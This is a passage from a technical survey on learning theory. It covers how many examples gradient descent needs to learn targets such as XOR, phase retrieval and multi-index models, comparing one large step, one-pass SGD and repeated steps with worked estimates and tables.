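|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00007 | 0.007 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.000007 | 0.0007 |

With a million examples, the error in a typical coordinate is less than a fifth of the signal, but the error vector is more than ten times as long as the signal vector. The lengths are equal at B = (π/2)·d², or about 160 million. So if a single large step replaces the old weights with the gradient, the neuron still points mostly in noise directions unless the batch is of order d². Glasgow's proof works with d examples per step, up to logarithmic factors, because over many small steps the signal compounds while the noise hardly changes.

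For Gaussian inputs, the same effect shows up in the label-weighted covariance matrix. With n examples, gradient descent multiplies w by the empirical version

Σ̂ = (1/n) · (ℓ′(0, y₁)·x₁x₁ᵀ + … + ℓ′(0, yₙ)·xₙxₙᵀ),

and not by its mean Σ. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so the operator norm of Σ̂ − Σ measures the worst error over all directions.

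In one fixed direction v, the quantity v·Σ̂v is an average of n independent numbers, so its error is about 1/√n. To bound the error in every direction, it is enough, up to a constant factor, to bound it on a set of at most 9ᵈ unit vectors that comes within 1/4 of every unit vector. A union bound over these 9ᵈ directions adds about 2.2·d to the exponent that B or n must offset, compared with log d for a union bound over d coordinates. The error in the worst direction is therefore of order √(d/n), provided that n is larger than d and the weights ℓ′(0, y) are bounded.

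Zhang and colleagues take the difference between Σ̂ and Σ to be of size √(d/n). Σ is zero on the noise directions, but Σ̂ has eigenvalues of order √(d/n) there. Multiplying a random unit vector w by Σ̂ gives a noise part of length about √(d/n) and a signal part of length about λ/√d, where λ is the signal eigenvalue of Σ. If λ is of order 1, the signal part is longer only when n exceeds about d². Multiplying by Σ̂ several times lowers this requirement, because each multiplication shrinks the noise relative to the signal.

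The assumption of bounded weights matters because a single example with a very large label can otherwise outweigh the signal. In phase retrieval the label is y = (u·x)², where u is the signal direction, and the largest of n such labels is about 2·log n. Since ‖x‖² is about d, that example adds an eigenvalue of about 2d·log(n)/n to the average of y·x·xᵀ, in the direction of its own input. The true signal eigenvalue is 3. By this rough count, at d = 10,000 this example outweighs the signal whenever n is below about 75,000.

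Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* for one neuron with a quadratic activation, trained on the correlation loss using all the data at every step and keeping the weight vector at length 1. If n grows more slowly than d·log d, the final overlap with u tends to zero. If the quadratic is capped at a fixed value, the extreme examples lose their influence and a constant multiple of d examples is enough for an overlap that does not vanish. A loss with a bounded derivative, such as the Huber loss, caps the weights ℓ′(0, y) in the same way.

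### Fresh batches and bounds for all weights

Bernstein's and Hoeffding's inequalities require the terms in the average to be independent. In the gradient for a neuron, each term depends on one example and on the current weights w. If every step draws new examples, w depends only on earlier batches. We can then treat w as fixed, apply the inequality to the new batch, and use the union bound over the T steps. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also does this, applying Hoeffding's inequality to independent minibatches.

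When training reuses examples, the argument fails at the second step because the weights now depend on the examples in the average. The weights may have moved toward directions in which this sample is misleading. The standard fix is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that the empirical gradient is accurate for all weight vectors simultaneously, including any that training produces.

Uniform convergence requires many samples for the same reason that bounding the operator norm does. The number of weight vectors needed to approximate all the others is exponential in d, so the union bound adds a term proportional to d to the exponent. Keeping the error below ε for every w therefore requires n to be at least about d/ε², up to logarithms. The signal at a random start is about 1/√d, so ε has to be about 1/√d and n about d².

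Uniform convergence needs n to be on the order of d², and a sharper proof could not lower this requirement. Suppose d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, with Gaussian inputs, and let w be the eigenvector of Σ̂ with the largest noise eigenvalue. The population push on this w is close to zero, but the empirical push has a length of at least about 0.1, ten times the signal at a random start. Thus some weight vectors have badly wrong gradients when n is much smaller than d². A random start is very unlikely to lie near one of them, so training can succeed even when uniform convergence fails.

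Glasgow notes that uniform convergence of the gradient also needs many examples for XOR, at least on the order of d², which is far more than SGD with fresh batches needs. A proof that gradient descent on a fixed set of about d examples learns XOR would therefore need a method other than uniform convergence. Kovačević and colleagues note that many analyses of full-batch gradient descent require more examples than one-pass SGD because they rely on uniform bounds. Their own result for the capped quadratic shows that this is a weakness of the proofs, since reusing the data does better on that problem than using it once.

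### One example per step

With fresh examples, SGD can also work when B = 1, even though each gradient is almost pure noise. The proofs for this case bound the error accumulated over many steps and don't require individual steps to be accurate.

Tan and Vershynin (2019), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval*, study a single weight vector w trained on labels y = |u·x| with the loss ½(|w·x| − y)² and a step size of 1/d. They track only the squared length of w and its signal component s = w·u, because the distribution of the next pair depends only on the current pair. They split the change in s over K steps into a drift, which is the sum of the expected changes given the state before each step, and a fluctuation, which is the sum of the deviations from those expectations.

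For a random start of length 1, their formulas give an expected change in s of about 0.27·s/d per step, with a standard deviation of about 1.2/d. At d = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 440 times the expected change. Over K steps, the expected changes add up to a drift proportional to K, while the random fluctuation grows only in proportion to √K because deviations in opposite directions partly cancel. After d steps, the fluctuation is about 0.012 and the drift is about 0.003. Both are of order 1/√d, like s itself, so for a while s changes mostly at random.

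Tan and Vershynin show that the fluctuation does not leave s stuck at zero, where the drift vanishes and learning would stall. The same randomness that can cancel s also keeps it from staying close to zero, and s can escape with either sign because the labels do not depend on the sign of u·x. Once s has escaped, the drift compounds. Growing by a factor of 100 at a rate of 0.27/d takes about 17·d steps, or 170,000 examples at d = 10,000. The theorem guarantees success with a probability that approaches 0.8 for large d, after order d·log d examples from any starting point, even one with zero overlap.

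A more general version is due to Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. It covers any problem in which the population loss depends only on the overlap with one signal direction, and in which the loss falls as a positive overlap grows. Write hₜ for the overlap after t steps, and let r be the information exponent, the degree of the first non-zero term when the population loss is expanded in powers of the overlap. For Gaussian inputs and a well-matched activation, it is the lowest degree in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials, the family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. Phase retrieval has r = 2. With the weights rescaled to length 1 after every step,

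hₜ ≈ hₜ₋₁ + η·c·(hₜ₋₁)^(r−1) − η·eₜ,

where c is a positive constant and eₜ is the error of one example's gradient along the signal direction. Given all earlier examples, eₜ has mean zero. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, and its terms are uncorrelated even though they depend on each other through the weights. Their variances therefore add, and after T steps the sum has a size of about η√T. Doob's inequality extends this from the final value to the largest value along the way, so one bound covers the whole run and no union bound over steps is necessary.

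The accumulated error must not exceed the starting overlap of 1/√d, so η²T can be at most about 1/d. T must also be large enough for the drift to raise the overlap to a constant size. For r = 2 the overlap grows by a factor of 1 + ηc per step, so this takes about log(d)/η steps. Together the two conditions give a step size of about 1/(d·log d) and about d·log²d examples. For r ≥ 3 the drift at the start is weaker and escaping takes about d^((r−2)/2)/η steps, which gives η ≈ d^(−r/2) and T ≈ d^(r−1), up to logarithms. Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that SGD of this kind fails with far fewer than d·log d examples for r = 2 and far fewer than d^(r−1) for r ≥ 3, within stated limits on the step size. The exponent r−1 is the same as in the batch size for k-sparse parity, with r in place of k.

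The summed error over all coordinates still matters here, but only through the rescaling. The gradient of one example has length about √d, almost all of it in noise directions. A step therefore adds about η²d to the squared length of w, and rescaling w to length 1 shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2. For r = 2, the drift increases the overlap by a fraction of ηc, which exceeds this shrinkage only if η is below about 2c/d. This argument therefore allows a step size of order 1/d at most.

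Training uses nearly all the examples in the early stage, before the overlap reaches a constant size. Ben Arous and colleagues show that, for r of at least 2, a number of examples proportional to d then brings the overlap close to 1. In simulations at d = 3,000, they used 300,000 examples for the target z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, which has r = 3. The runs differed visibly from one another until the overlap became large. For both targets, 1.5 million examples were enough when the runs started from an overlap of 0.5, and these runs stayed close to the population dynamics.

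Increasing the batch size B from one toward d reduces the number of steps by processing more examples in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total number of examples needed. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, which permits a larger step size. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), the total number of examples stays the same as the number of steps falls, for batches up to order d^(r/2), which is d when r = 2. In its simulations on two hard multi-index targets, extragradient descent, which uses a two-part update, needed the same number of examples with B = d as with B = 1, but 1/d as many steps. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) finds that in one-pass SGD, batches larger than the input dimension do not shorten training further, because negative feedback terms dominate the dynamics.

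When both layers of a ReLU network are trained together on XOR, the proof still requires the large batch. Glasgow leaves batch size one as an open question and suggests that the drift-and-martingale method might settle it.

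## What one large step can do

Gradient descent can use the whole sample in a single step instead of one example in each of many steps. Theorists studied this case closely from 2022 onward because the first step starts from purely random weights and they could calculate its effect exactly.

The procedure first updates every wⱼ by one gradient step with a large step size, keeping the second-layer weights at their random starting values. It then freezes the first layer and fits the second layer by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to ‖a‖². Ridge regression has a closed-form solution, so the outcome depends on how the single step changed the first layer.

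### The rank-one spike

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the step for Gaussian inputs when n, d and m grow together in fixed proportion. The second-layer weights start at a size of about 1/√m, and the push on neuron j is

aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Split σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) into its mean μ = E[σ′(z)], where z is a standard Gaussian, and a remainder that fluctuates around zero. The mean contributes

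aⱼ · μ · β̂, with β̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The vector β̂ is the same for every neuron and only the multiplier aⱼ differs, so the shared parts of all m pushes form a matrix of rank one. In a single neuron, the remainder can be as long as the shared part, but the remainders point in different directions across neurons, while the shared parts all lie along β̂. Ba and colleagues proved that, in operator norm, the remainders make up only a fraction of order (log n)²/√n of the gradient matrix.

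The average of β̂ is E[y x], which is the linear part of the target. Sampling error adds a noise vector with a squared length of about E[y²]·d/n. If ρ is the length of E[y x], the overlap between β̂ and the true linear direction is

ρ / √(ρ² + E[y²]·d/n).

The same formula appears in Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. For the target y = tanh(u·x), it gives an overlap of 0.69 when n = d, 0.84 when n = 2.5d and 0.95 when n = 10d. At d = 10,000 a random vector has an overlap of about 0.01, so one step on a batch of 10,000 examples should raise the overlap from about 0.01 to 0.69.

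The updated weight matrix is the random starting matrix plus a rank-one "spike". The step size η determines whether the matrix's leading singular vector, the input direction it stretches most, overlaps with the target direction. For m = d, the formula of Ba and colleagues simplifies to a threshold at θ = 1, where θ = η·μ·‖β̂‖. Below the threshold, the overlap is zero in the limit. Above it, the squared overlap is (1 − 1/θ²) times the squared overlap of β̂ with the target direction. With a tanh activation, a tanh target and n = 2.5d, θ reaches 1 at η ≈ 2.3, and η = 4 gives an overlap of 0.69.

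### How large the step must be

A visible spike in the weight matrix is not enough to learn a nonlinear function. With η of order 1, each neuron's weight vector moves by only about 1/√m of its length. The spike appears because all m neurons move along the same line, but the activation acts on each neuron separately. σ is nearly linear over such a small shift, so the features gain little more than a linear function of β̂·x.

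Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations, ridge regression on these features has the same test error as regression on a noisy linear model. Ridge regression therefore cannot beat the best linear predictor after any fixed number of steps of this size. One such step still improves on the untrained features whenever both the activation and the target have a linear part, but the gain vanishes as m/d grows.

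With η of order √m, the step changes each neuron's weight vector by about the vector's own length. The neuron's input w·x becomes the old random part plus κ(u·x), where u is the learned direction and κ is proportional to the neuron's aⱼ. Across neurons, the old part behaves like independent Gaussian noise ξ. Averaging many neurons with similar aⱼ removes the noise and leaves E[σ(κ(u·x) + ξ)], a nonlinear function of u·x.

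If the activation and target are both the error function erf, this average equals erf(κ(u·x)/√3), so neurons with κ = √3 reproduce the target exactly. Ba and colleagues proved that the test error is then at most of order d/n if the regression uses fresh examples. When both functions are tanh, the error falls below that of the best linear predictor once n/d is large enough. They stress that this improvement holds only for some pairs of activation and target. It is also small in absolute terms, because the best linear predictor already explains about 91% of the variance of an erf target.

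Other papers write the large step as η of order m or d, because they place the factors of √m differently. In each case the neurons move by about their own length.

Ba and colleagues left open what happens between the two step sizes. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) reports a 2024 analysis that answers this. With η = m^α, the test error changes abruptly at α = (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) for each whole number ℓ. Comparing sizes explains these values. The shift in a neuron's input is about m^(α−1/2), so its ℓ-th power is about m^(ℓ(α−1/2)). Over the table of n examples by m neurons, this power adds a component of size about m·m^(ℓ(α−1/2)), which exceeds the random part's size of √m once α > (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ).

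| Exponent α of the step size | Highest power of u·x that stands out |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 |
| 1/2 | no fixed limit |

### One direction, and what the second layer adds

The vector β̂ is a single direction, even if the target depends on several. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that one step with a batch of order d learns only this direction. If m is also of order d, the second layer can then fit any function of the projection on the learned direction, but only linear functions of the other coordinates, with coefficients that may depend on that projection.

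For the target y = x₁ + x₁x₂, one large step learns the direction of x₁. The product x₁x₂ is linear in x₂ once x₁ is known, so the second layer can fit it. For y = x₁ + x₂x₃, the step again learns x₁, but this does not help it fit x₂x₃. In simulations at d = 256 with batches of 4d to 16d, Dandi and colleagues found that test error was much lower than with random features on the first target but no lower on the second.

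Cui and colleagues calculated the test error for targets that depend on one direction. They replaced the trained first layer with a random matrix plus a spike, whose strength and alignment they set to the values after one large step. They then applied the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics. The predicted curves agree closely with simulations of the original networks at d = 2,000.

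Their formulas also show that one step generally leaves some error, even with an unlimited batch. If all the aⱼ start at the same value and the step size is fixed, the learned function of u·x can only be a combination of two fixed functions. If the aⱼ start at several different values, each value contributes two functions, so the network can fit more targets. Random second-layer weights therefore help, because they give neurons different effective step sizes.

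### The cost of one step without a linear part

For XOR and phase retrieval, E[y x] is zero, so β̂ contains only noise. The signal has to come from a weaker term in the gradient.

Damian and colleagues expand the average gradient of a ReLU neuron at a random start in powers of 1/√d. After they subtract the mean and the best linear fit from the labels, the leading term is proportional to Hw, where H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. When w has length 1, this term has length about 1/√d and the next has length about 1/d. The signal therefore exceeds the sampling error only when n is above about d², as with the label-weighted covariance matrix.

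The procedure sets the weight decay to 1/η, which cancels the old weights exactly. Each neuron's weight vector becomes a multiple of Hw, a random vector in the space of signal directions, plus errors. The procedure then draws new random biases and fits the second layer, which amounts to using random features in k dimensions instead of d.

The subtraction is necessary because a linear part contributes a push of order 1 that is the same for every neuron up to the factor aⱼ, and this would swamp Hw. Dandi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations without the subtraction. When the target had a linear part, all neurons lined up along one direction, with both d² and d³ examples.

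Damian and colleagues tested one gradient step followed by regression at d = 10, on a target that depends on one direction of the input. Half of the target's variance came from a polynomial of degree 2 and half from one of degree 4. The procedure brought the error close to the noise floor, while random features and the neural tangent kernel fitted only the quadratic half. The gradient step can find the direction from the quadratic half alone, and the second layer can then fit the quartic half as a function of one variable. The difference between the methods was clear, but a dimension of 10 is too small to test the d² scaling.

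In 2022 it was unclear whether the d² samples were necessary or an artifact of the proof. Damian and colleagues' lower bound for such targets ruled out only sample sizes below d. Dandi and colleagues settled the question for a single step. Let ℓ be the leap index, which extends the information exponent to targets with several directions. If n is smaller than d^ℓ by a factor of any fixed positive power of d, the share of every neuron's squared length that lies in the signal directions tends to zero. With n of order d^ℓ and a suitable step size, that share stays above a positive constant.

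The same comparison of lengths gives the exponent. The signal in the gradient has length about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) and the sampling error has length about √(d/n), so the signal is larger when n exceeds d^ℓ.

| ℓ | Example | Length of the signal | Examples for one step | The same at d = 10,000 | One-pass SGD, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tanh(u·x) | 1 | d | 10⁴ | d |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 1/√d | d² | 10⁸ | d |
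| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 1/d | d³ | 10¹² | d² |

The last column applies the results of Ben Arous and colleagues, which concern targets with one direction, to the same values of ℓ. It shows that the need for d² examples comes from taking only one step. Later multi-step analyses have replaced the one-step bounds as estimates of how much data a network needs, though the one-step results still correctly describe the first step. Glasgow's proof for XOR uses about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and Zhang and colleagues come close to the same count for Gaussian multi-index models.

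Dandi and colleagues justify the giant batch by arguing that many machines can compute its gradient in parallel. They estimate that this takes time of order d + log n, while SGD on one example at a time must run its steps in sequence and takes time of order at least d^(ℓ/2+1).

### Sparse parity in one step

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap in 2022 to show that a single gradient step can reveal the relevant coordinates of a k-sparse parity. The step needs a batch of order d^k·log(d/ε), where ε is the target error. Their Theorem 4 covers even k, odd d, the hinge loss and starting weights of ±1.

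As in the procedure of Damian and colleagues, weight decay erases the old weights in the first step. Consider a neuron whose k relevant starting weights all have the same sign, and suppose this sign matches that of its second-layer weight in the way the gradient formula requires. The step size brings each of its relevant weights to about 1/(2k) and leaves the others near zero. The neuron then computes approximately

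σ((x₁ + … + xₖ)/(2k) + b).

The parity of k signs depends only on their sum, and it alternates between +1 and −1 as the sum rises in steps of 2. Neurons with different biases bend at different values of the sum, so the second layer can combine them into the required zigzag.

Barak and colleagues also proved that, because of the Fourier gap, about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithms, are enough for the k largest entries of the gradient to be the relevant ones. The network needs a larger batch because w·x adds up the errors in all the irrelevant weights, and their sum is about √d times a single error. Each error therefore has to shrink by a factor of √d, which multiplies the batch by d.

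Only the first layer is trained in a single step. Barak and colleagues train the second layer by SGD, and the number of steps grows with d. The main text gives a step count of order k³m²d/ε², while the full statement in the appendix gives k³md²/ε². The later method of Kou and colleagues has replaced this theorem as the more efficient approach, because its thresholded updates need only batches of order d^(k−1), up to logarithms.

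### What a second step adds

The most recent of these analyses, by Moniri and Hassani, describes the weights through a second large step, again with n, d and m in proportion. In suitably rotated coordinates, the target is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + ….

After the first step, neuron j has the weights wⱼ + η₁μaⱼβ̂, so its input contains the extra term η₁μaⱼ(β̂·x). In the second gradient, expand σ′ in powers of this term. The q-th power contributes a multiple of aⱼ^(q+1) times the vector

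v_q = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (β̂·xᵢ)^q xᵢ.

For q = 0 this is another estimate of the linear part. For q = 1 it is the empirical average of y·x·xᵀ multiplied by β̂, and higher q give further vectors. Because aⱼ, aⱼ² and aⱼ³ vary differently from neuron to neuron, the contributions do not combine into a single direction, and the second gradient no longer has rank one.

Dandi and colleagues give the example y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², for which the first step learns the direction (1, 1). The first two diagonal entries of the average of y·x·xᵀ are 2 and −2, so v₁ points along (2, −2), a direction the first step did not learn. For y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², the two entries are equal, and v₁ points along (1, 1) again. Dandi and colleagues had already proved that, for networks of fixed width and fresh batches of order d, large steps learn both directions of the first target in two steps and never separate the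 two directions of the second.

For wide networks, Moniri and Hassani give the exact number of additional vectors that stand out from the random weights. With step sizes η₁ = m^α₁ and η₂ = m^α₂, both exponents below 1/2, this number is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. Each further power of the shift is smaller by a factor of m^(1/2−α₁), and the second step size has to make up for it. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.2 there are no additional vectors, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step of size η₁ + η₂. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 there are two. At m = 20,000, those exponents give step sizes of about 20 and 52.

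| | One large step | Two large steps, fresh batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matrix | close to rank one | second gradient has several directions if the step sizes are large enough |
| Learned from about d examples | one combination of the directions with a linear part | several combinations of those directions |
| Directions without a linear part, in a sum of single-projection functions | none | none |

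Moniri and Hassani prove that when the second step uses fresh data, the vectors it adds to the weights have zero overlap, in the limit, with any target direction whose function gⱼ has no linear part. The second step can therefore separate directions that the first step merged into one sum, but it cannot find a direction missing from that sum. Computing both steps on the same batch removes this restriction for some targets. The theorems describe the weights and do not cover the test error.

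The second step matters most for narrow networks. Dandi and colleagues proved that if the width stays fixed as d grows, the second layer can fit only the part of the target that depends on directions the first layer has already learned. For x₁ + x₁x₂, a network with width of order d can fit the product after one step, but a network of fixed width first has to learn the direction of x₂. XOR has no linear part to learn first, so no fixed number of large steps learns it with fresh batches of size of order d.

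## How many steps to take

On XOR, about d² examples are needed for the signal in the weights to exceed the noise after one gradient step. Training for many steps reduces this to about d, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of steps required grows only with the logarithm of d. However, training the first layer for too long can make the weaker signal directions disappear.

### Where the logarithm comes from

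Suppose a signal component of a neuron starts at 1/√d and grows by a factor of 1 + c at every step, while the rest of the neuron keeps a length of about 1. The component reaches order 1 when (1 + c)ᵀ = √d, which gives

T = log d / (2·log(1 + c)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For small c this is about log d/(2c). Since c is proportional to the step size η, the number of steps is of order (log d)/η.

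For XOR with a ReLU network, the population gradient gives c = η/√(2π), or about 0.4η. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the useful component by 1.04, so at d = 10,000 it takes 118 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1. Over those steps, the harmful component shrinks by a factor of about 120. Squaring d doubles the number of steps.

| d | Steps at η = 0.1 | Steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 118 | 1,157 |
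| 10⁶ | 177 | 1,735 |
| 10⁸ | 236 | 2,314 |

The proportional growth law slightly overestimates growth near the end, because the push on the useful component levels off at √2/4 ≈ 0.35 times |a|. If |a| and the noise part both stay at 1, this adds about four steps to the 118. The random start matters more, since a neuron that begins with three times the typical overlap needs 28 fewer steps. Some neurons in a network therefore pick up the signal well before others.

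Glasgow's theorem has the same form. It covers step sizes from d^(−C) up to 1/(log d)^C, for a large constant C, and guarantees a small loss within C·(log d)/η steps. Every step uses a fresh batch of at least d·(log d)^C examples, whatever the step size, so halving η doubles the number of examples without improving the guarantee. The logarithm comes from the first phase of training, in which the signal overtakes the noise. The second phase, in which the network enlarges the signal and balances the four clusters, takes only about (log log d)/η steps.

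The product ηT, called the training time, has to grow with d, which rules out some standard tools. Many analyses let d or the width go to infinity while the training time stays fixed. In that limit the starting overlap is zero, and multiplying it by a constant factor leaves it at zero. Glasgow notes that this is why mean-field methods, which track the distribution of all neurons in a very wide network, break down for XOR when applied directly.

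Experiments on a smaller system show the same split between a slow start and a fast finish. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, for a network with only two neurons. The neurons must first break a symmetry between them, which takes time roughly proportional to log d. The paper's formula suggests a slope of 1/2, which is what log √d = ½·log d would give. The time from then until the network reaches the best solution hardly changes with d. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) proves a bound for online SGD that is also proportional to log d when the other parameters are fixed.

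### Repeated multiplication by the same matrix

For Gaussian inputs, Zhang and colleagues need far fewer steps. They train the first layer for T steps on a fixed set of n examples, then retrain the second layer on another n. Each step replaces w with a multiple of Σ̂w, where Σ̂ is the empirical label-weighted covariance matrix. After T steps the neuron points along Σ̂ᵀw, where T is an exponent. This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the directions that a matrix stretches most.

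Write the eigenvalues of the population matrix Σ in the k signal directions as λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₖ, scaled so that λ₁ = 1, and let κ = λ₁/λₖ. The strongest signal direction then has eigenvalue 1 and the weakest has eigenvalue 1/κ. In the noise directions, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are at most about √(d/n). Starting from a random vector of length 1, T multiplications leave

- a noise part of length about (√(d/n))ᵀ,
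- a weakest signal part of length about κ⁻ᵀ/√d.

With d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and two signal directions with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, these estimates give:

| Steps T | Noise part | Strong signal part | Weak signal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000625 |

After one step the noise is still ten times as long as the strong signal part. After three steps both signal parts exceed it.

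Training on XOR with small steps takes 118 steps to do the same job, because small steps without weight decay keep the old random vector and the signal has to grow by a factor of 100 to match it. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the strong part of the signal keeps its length and the noise shrinks by a factor of √(n/d) per step. With 100 times as many examples as dimensions, each step removes 90% of the noise.

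The required number of examples follows from asking that the weakest signal part be at least as long as the noise:

κ⁻ᵀ/√d ≥ (√(d/n))ᵀ.

Taking the T-th root of both sides, squaring and solving for n gives

n ≥ κ²·d^(1+1/T).

One step needs d² examples, which agrees with the one-step results. Two steps need d^1.5, three need d^1.33, and four need d^1.25. Each additional step lowers the exponent by less than the one before.

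### Why too many steps lose the weaker directions

The last column of the table shows the drawback of a long first stage. The weak part of the signal halves relative to the strong part at every step. After ten steps the strong part is 1,024 times as long as the weak part, and every neuron points almost exactly in the strong direction.

The weak part would still be useful if there were no sampling error to hide it. The leading eigenvector of Σ̂ differs from the true strong direction by up to about √(d/n), which is 0.1 in the example, so a strong part of length 0.01 has a false component of up to 0.001 along the weak direction. This component is the same fraction of the strong part in every neuron, so it contains no separate information about the weak direction. The true weak part is 0.00125 after three steps and 0.000625 after four. By these estimates, three is the only number of steps that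 works with a million examples, because the noise is still too long after two and the weak direction is lost after four.

The estimate of the false component is a worst case. Most of the error in the leading eigenvector lies in the many noise directions, and the part along any one signal direction can be much smaller than 0.1. The proof may therefore require more examples than training does.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem by writing Σ̂ = Σ + H, where H is the sampling error, with operator norm γ of about √(d/n), and multiplying out (Σ + H)ᵀ. This produces 2ᵀ products:

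- One product contains only H. Applied to the starting vector, it has length at most γᵀ.
- Every other product contains Σ at least once. Σ removes everything outside the k signal directions, where a random vector has a length of at most about √(log d/d). The T products with exactly one H together contribute at most about T·γ·√(log d/d), and products with more factors of H are smaller still.

Both errors must be shorter than the weakest signal part, κ⁻ᵀ/√d. The first condition gives the bound on n derived above. The second gives n ≥ T²·κ^(2T)·d·log d. The theorem combines them:

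n ≥ constant · (T²·κ^(2T)·d·log d + κ²·d^(1+1/T)).

The theorem holds for any T that grows more slowly than log d and for any target that is a polynomial of fixed degree in the k projections, under the conditions on Σ, the loss and the activation from the earlier sections. It also assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ are all positive, so as stated it does not cover XOR on Gaussian inputs, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. However, the comparison of lengths uses only the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and a negative eigenvalue only flips the sign of a component at each step.

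In the theorem's bound, the first term rises with T and the second falls. Ignoring polynomial factors of T and log d, they balance when κ^(2T) = d^(1/T), or T = √(log d/(2·log κ)). Zhang and colleagues use the simpler choice √(log d/log κ), rounded up, which has the same order of growth. The number of examples is then

n = constant · κ²·(log d)²·d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)).

The extra exponent 2√(log κ/log d) tends to zero as d grows, so n grows more slowly than d^1.01 or any other power of d with a fixed exponent above 1. Zhang and colleagues call this near the information-theoretic limit, because no method can succeed with fewer than order d examples. But the exponent falls very slowly. For κ = 2, the total exponent is 1.55 at d = 10⁴, 1.45 at d = 10⁶ and 1.32 at d = 10¹².

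The best T grows as the square root of log d, not as log d, because of the factor κ^(2T). At T = log d, this factor equals d^(2·log κ), which is d^1.39 for κ = 2. The first term alone would then require more than d^2.39 examples, which is more than a single step requires.

### The best T at a realistic size

The theorem leaves its constant unspecified. Setting it to 1 gives a rough idea of how the trade-off works at d = 10,000 and κ = 2:

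| T | Examples to keep the weak direction | Examples to suppress the noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5.9 × 10⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁶ | 1 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ |

At d = 10,000, two steps need the fewest examples. The asymptotic recipe gives √(9.21/0.69) = 3.6, which rounds up to four steps, and four steps need about as many examples as one. Keeping the factor of 2 in the balance gives 2.6, which is closer to two. With the constant set to 1, three steps need fewer examples than two only when d exceeds about 4.5 million. This threshold is high mostly because of the logarithmic factors T² and log d. Without them, three steps would already need fewer examples than two at d = 10,000.

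If all signal eigenvalues are equal, so that κ = 1, extra steps increase the bound on the number of examples much less. The bound is then smallest at T = 3, at about a million examples, and rises to only 1.6 million at T = 4.

Extra steps also make the second stage harder. To use the weak direction, the second layer needs large weights to make up for the direction's short length, and these weights amplify errors. For a polynomial target of degree p and a loss with a bounded derivative, the bound on the final test error contains the factor κ^(2pT). With a quadratic target and κ = 2, each extra step multiplies this factor by 16.

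The need to stop early comes partly from the two-stage procedure. During the first stage the network's output stays close to zero, so the gradient always uses the original labels and keeps favouring the strong direction. Zhang and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that a network trained in both layers at once can find a suitable stopping time by itself. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* describes how this could happen. For targets with information exponent 2 and training from small weights, it predicts a cascade in which the network learns the top directions of the population matrix one after another. Once the network has fitted the part of the label that depends on the strongest direction, only the remaining error drives the gradient, so that direction no longer dominates and the next one can grow.

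The cascade takes longer than learning one direction. With small steps, a direction with half the eigenvalue of another grows at half the exponential rate. If both components start at 0.01, the weaker one has only reached 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1, and it needs as much time again to reach 1.

### The sample-size experiment

Zhang and colleagues measured how many examples a small network needs as d grows. The target was (x₁² + ½x₂²)/√2.5, and the network had four neurons with the activation t². For each d, they drew n = d^α examples and searched for the smallest exponent α between 1.1 and 1.8 that brought the test error below a threshold. They averaged the result over five random seeds and repeated the search for thresholds of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

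At all three thresholds, the required exponent fell as d grew, and it was larger for stricter thresholds. Zhang and colleagues read this as convergence toward 1, in agreement with the theorem.

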